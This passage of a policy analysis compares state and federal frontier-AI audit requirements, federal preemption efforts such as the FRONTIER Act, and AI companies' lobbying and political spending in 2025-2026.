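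Illinois requires the auditor to check only whether the company follows its own framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had read its own rule correctly, but not whether the rule was adequate. SB 1047 would have required an opinion on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which is much harder to audit. A federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, includes both kinds of check.

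| Law or bill | Who would need an outside auditor | What the auditor would judge | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of covered models | Whether the developer met its safety duties, including reasonable care | Yes, yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, in force | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers that become large enough | Compliance with the law | Once, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) |
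| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Whether the company follows its own framework | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large developers | Whether the company follows its own framework | Yes, yearly, if Congress passes it |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Whether the framework is good enough to contain catastrophic risk | Yes, continuously, if Congress passes it |

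The entry for New York is uncertain because KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, which would mean New York has no audit requirement.

California's legislature also considered two bills about auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies, and a certificate would have helped them in lawsuits. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor.

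An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who plans to reintroduce a safety bill in Utah, told a panel that lawmakers there were weighing this problem (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. TechNet had a similar complaint. It has some merit, but checking whether a company kept a written promise requires less of a national standard than judging whether it took reasonable care.

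### Attempts to override state law

Companies would escape many of these duties if the federal government overrode state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.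 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. California's attorney general had joined 23 others in opposing another attempt to override state laws, through the Federal Communications Commission, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

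The FRONTIER Act is a more serious threat to SB 53 because Congress does have the power to override it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. As first written, it would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and Illinois laws. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to have frameworks, undergo audits and report incidents. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

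Under this exchange, Californians would have gained compulsory audits, but their legislature would have lost its power to respond to the next surprise. The sponsors' earlier June draft limited the override to three years unless Congress renewed it, but Fiefia considers even that "a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, welcomed the bill itself but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

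The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep an audit stricter than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, though they thought Washington should handle risks of national scope. Those presumably include catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the governors' request may not protect SB 53.

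At the December panel, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some movement, but perhaps not a comprehensive law.

### What the companies asked for, and what they paid for

In 2024 OpenAI opposed any state regulation of frontier safety. In 2026 it supported the Illinois audits, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to the writer Goryachev, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack as its reason and called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that state laws would come first in the absence of a federal one. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The opinion newsletter Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, adds in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*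 that the company's lobbyists were backing the FRONTIER Act's regulatory provisions.

These requests all called for binding duties, and they went further than anything OpenAI had accepted in 2024. But the federal bill would then have displaced state laws, so in supporting it OpenAI was partly supporting the removal of duties. The Illinois law is also far milder than SB 1047 because it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models.

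Anthropic wanted a binding duty in Illinois too, on terms it had helped to shape, while xAI wanted duties removed. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state replaced with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047, but neither law that xAI challenged concerns AI catastrophe.

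The CCIA urged Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association prefers a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The CCIA has not said publicly whether it would accept compulsory audits in exchange for a national standard.

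On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company can consistently sign a voluntary pact and ask for a law, but a pact gives legislators who dislike regulation a reason not to pass one.

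The industry's money went to both sides. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and favors national rules over state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both sums predate the main election campaign. Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco, benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, Mission Local reports. Brockman and these employees were spending their own money, so their donations are not evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

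### What employees and the laws' authors asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, asked only for the tools to slow AI development. It did not call for a slowdown, although Mission Local describes it that way.

Even so, the signatories went further than the employees who had supported SB 1047's enforceable tests and safeguards. They wanted the government to be able to affect how fast the companies move, a power no company's safety team has over its rivals. Executives could slow their own companies without Washington's help, so their signatures suggest that they see little use in stopping alone, as Anthropic does in its revised safety policy.

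In early September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders verifying that each company kept to it. All three had written binding laws and said the agreement should not replace government action, but they wanted it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. A company could still refuse to join or later withdraw, a weakness of voluntary promises that Wiener had criticized when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
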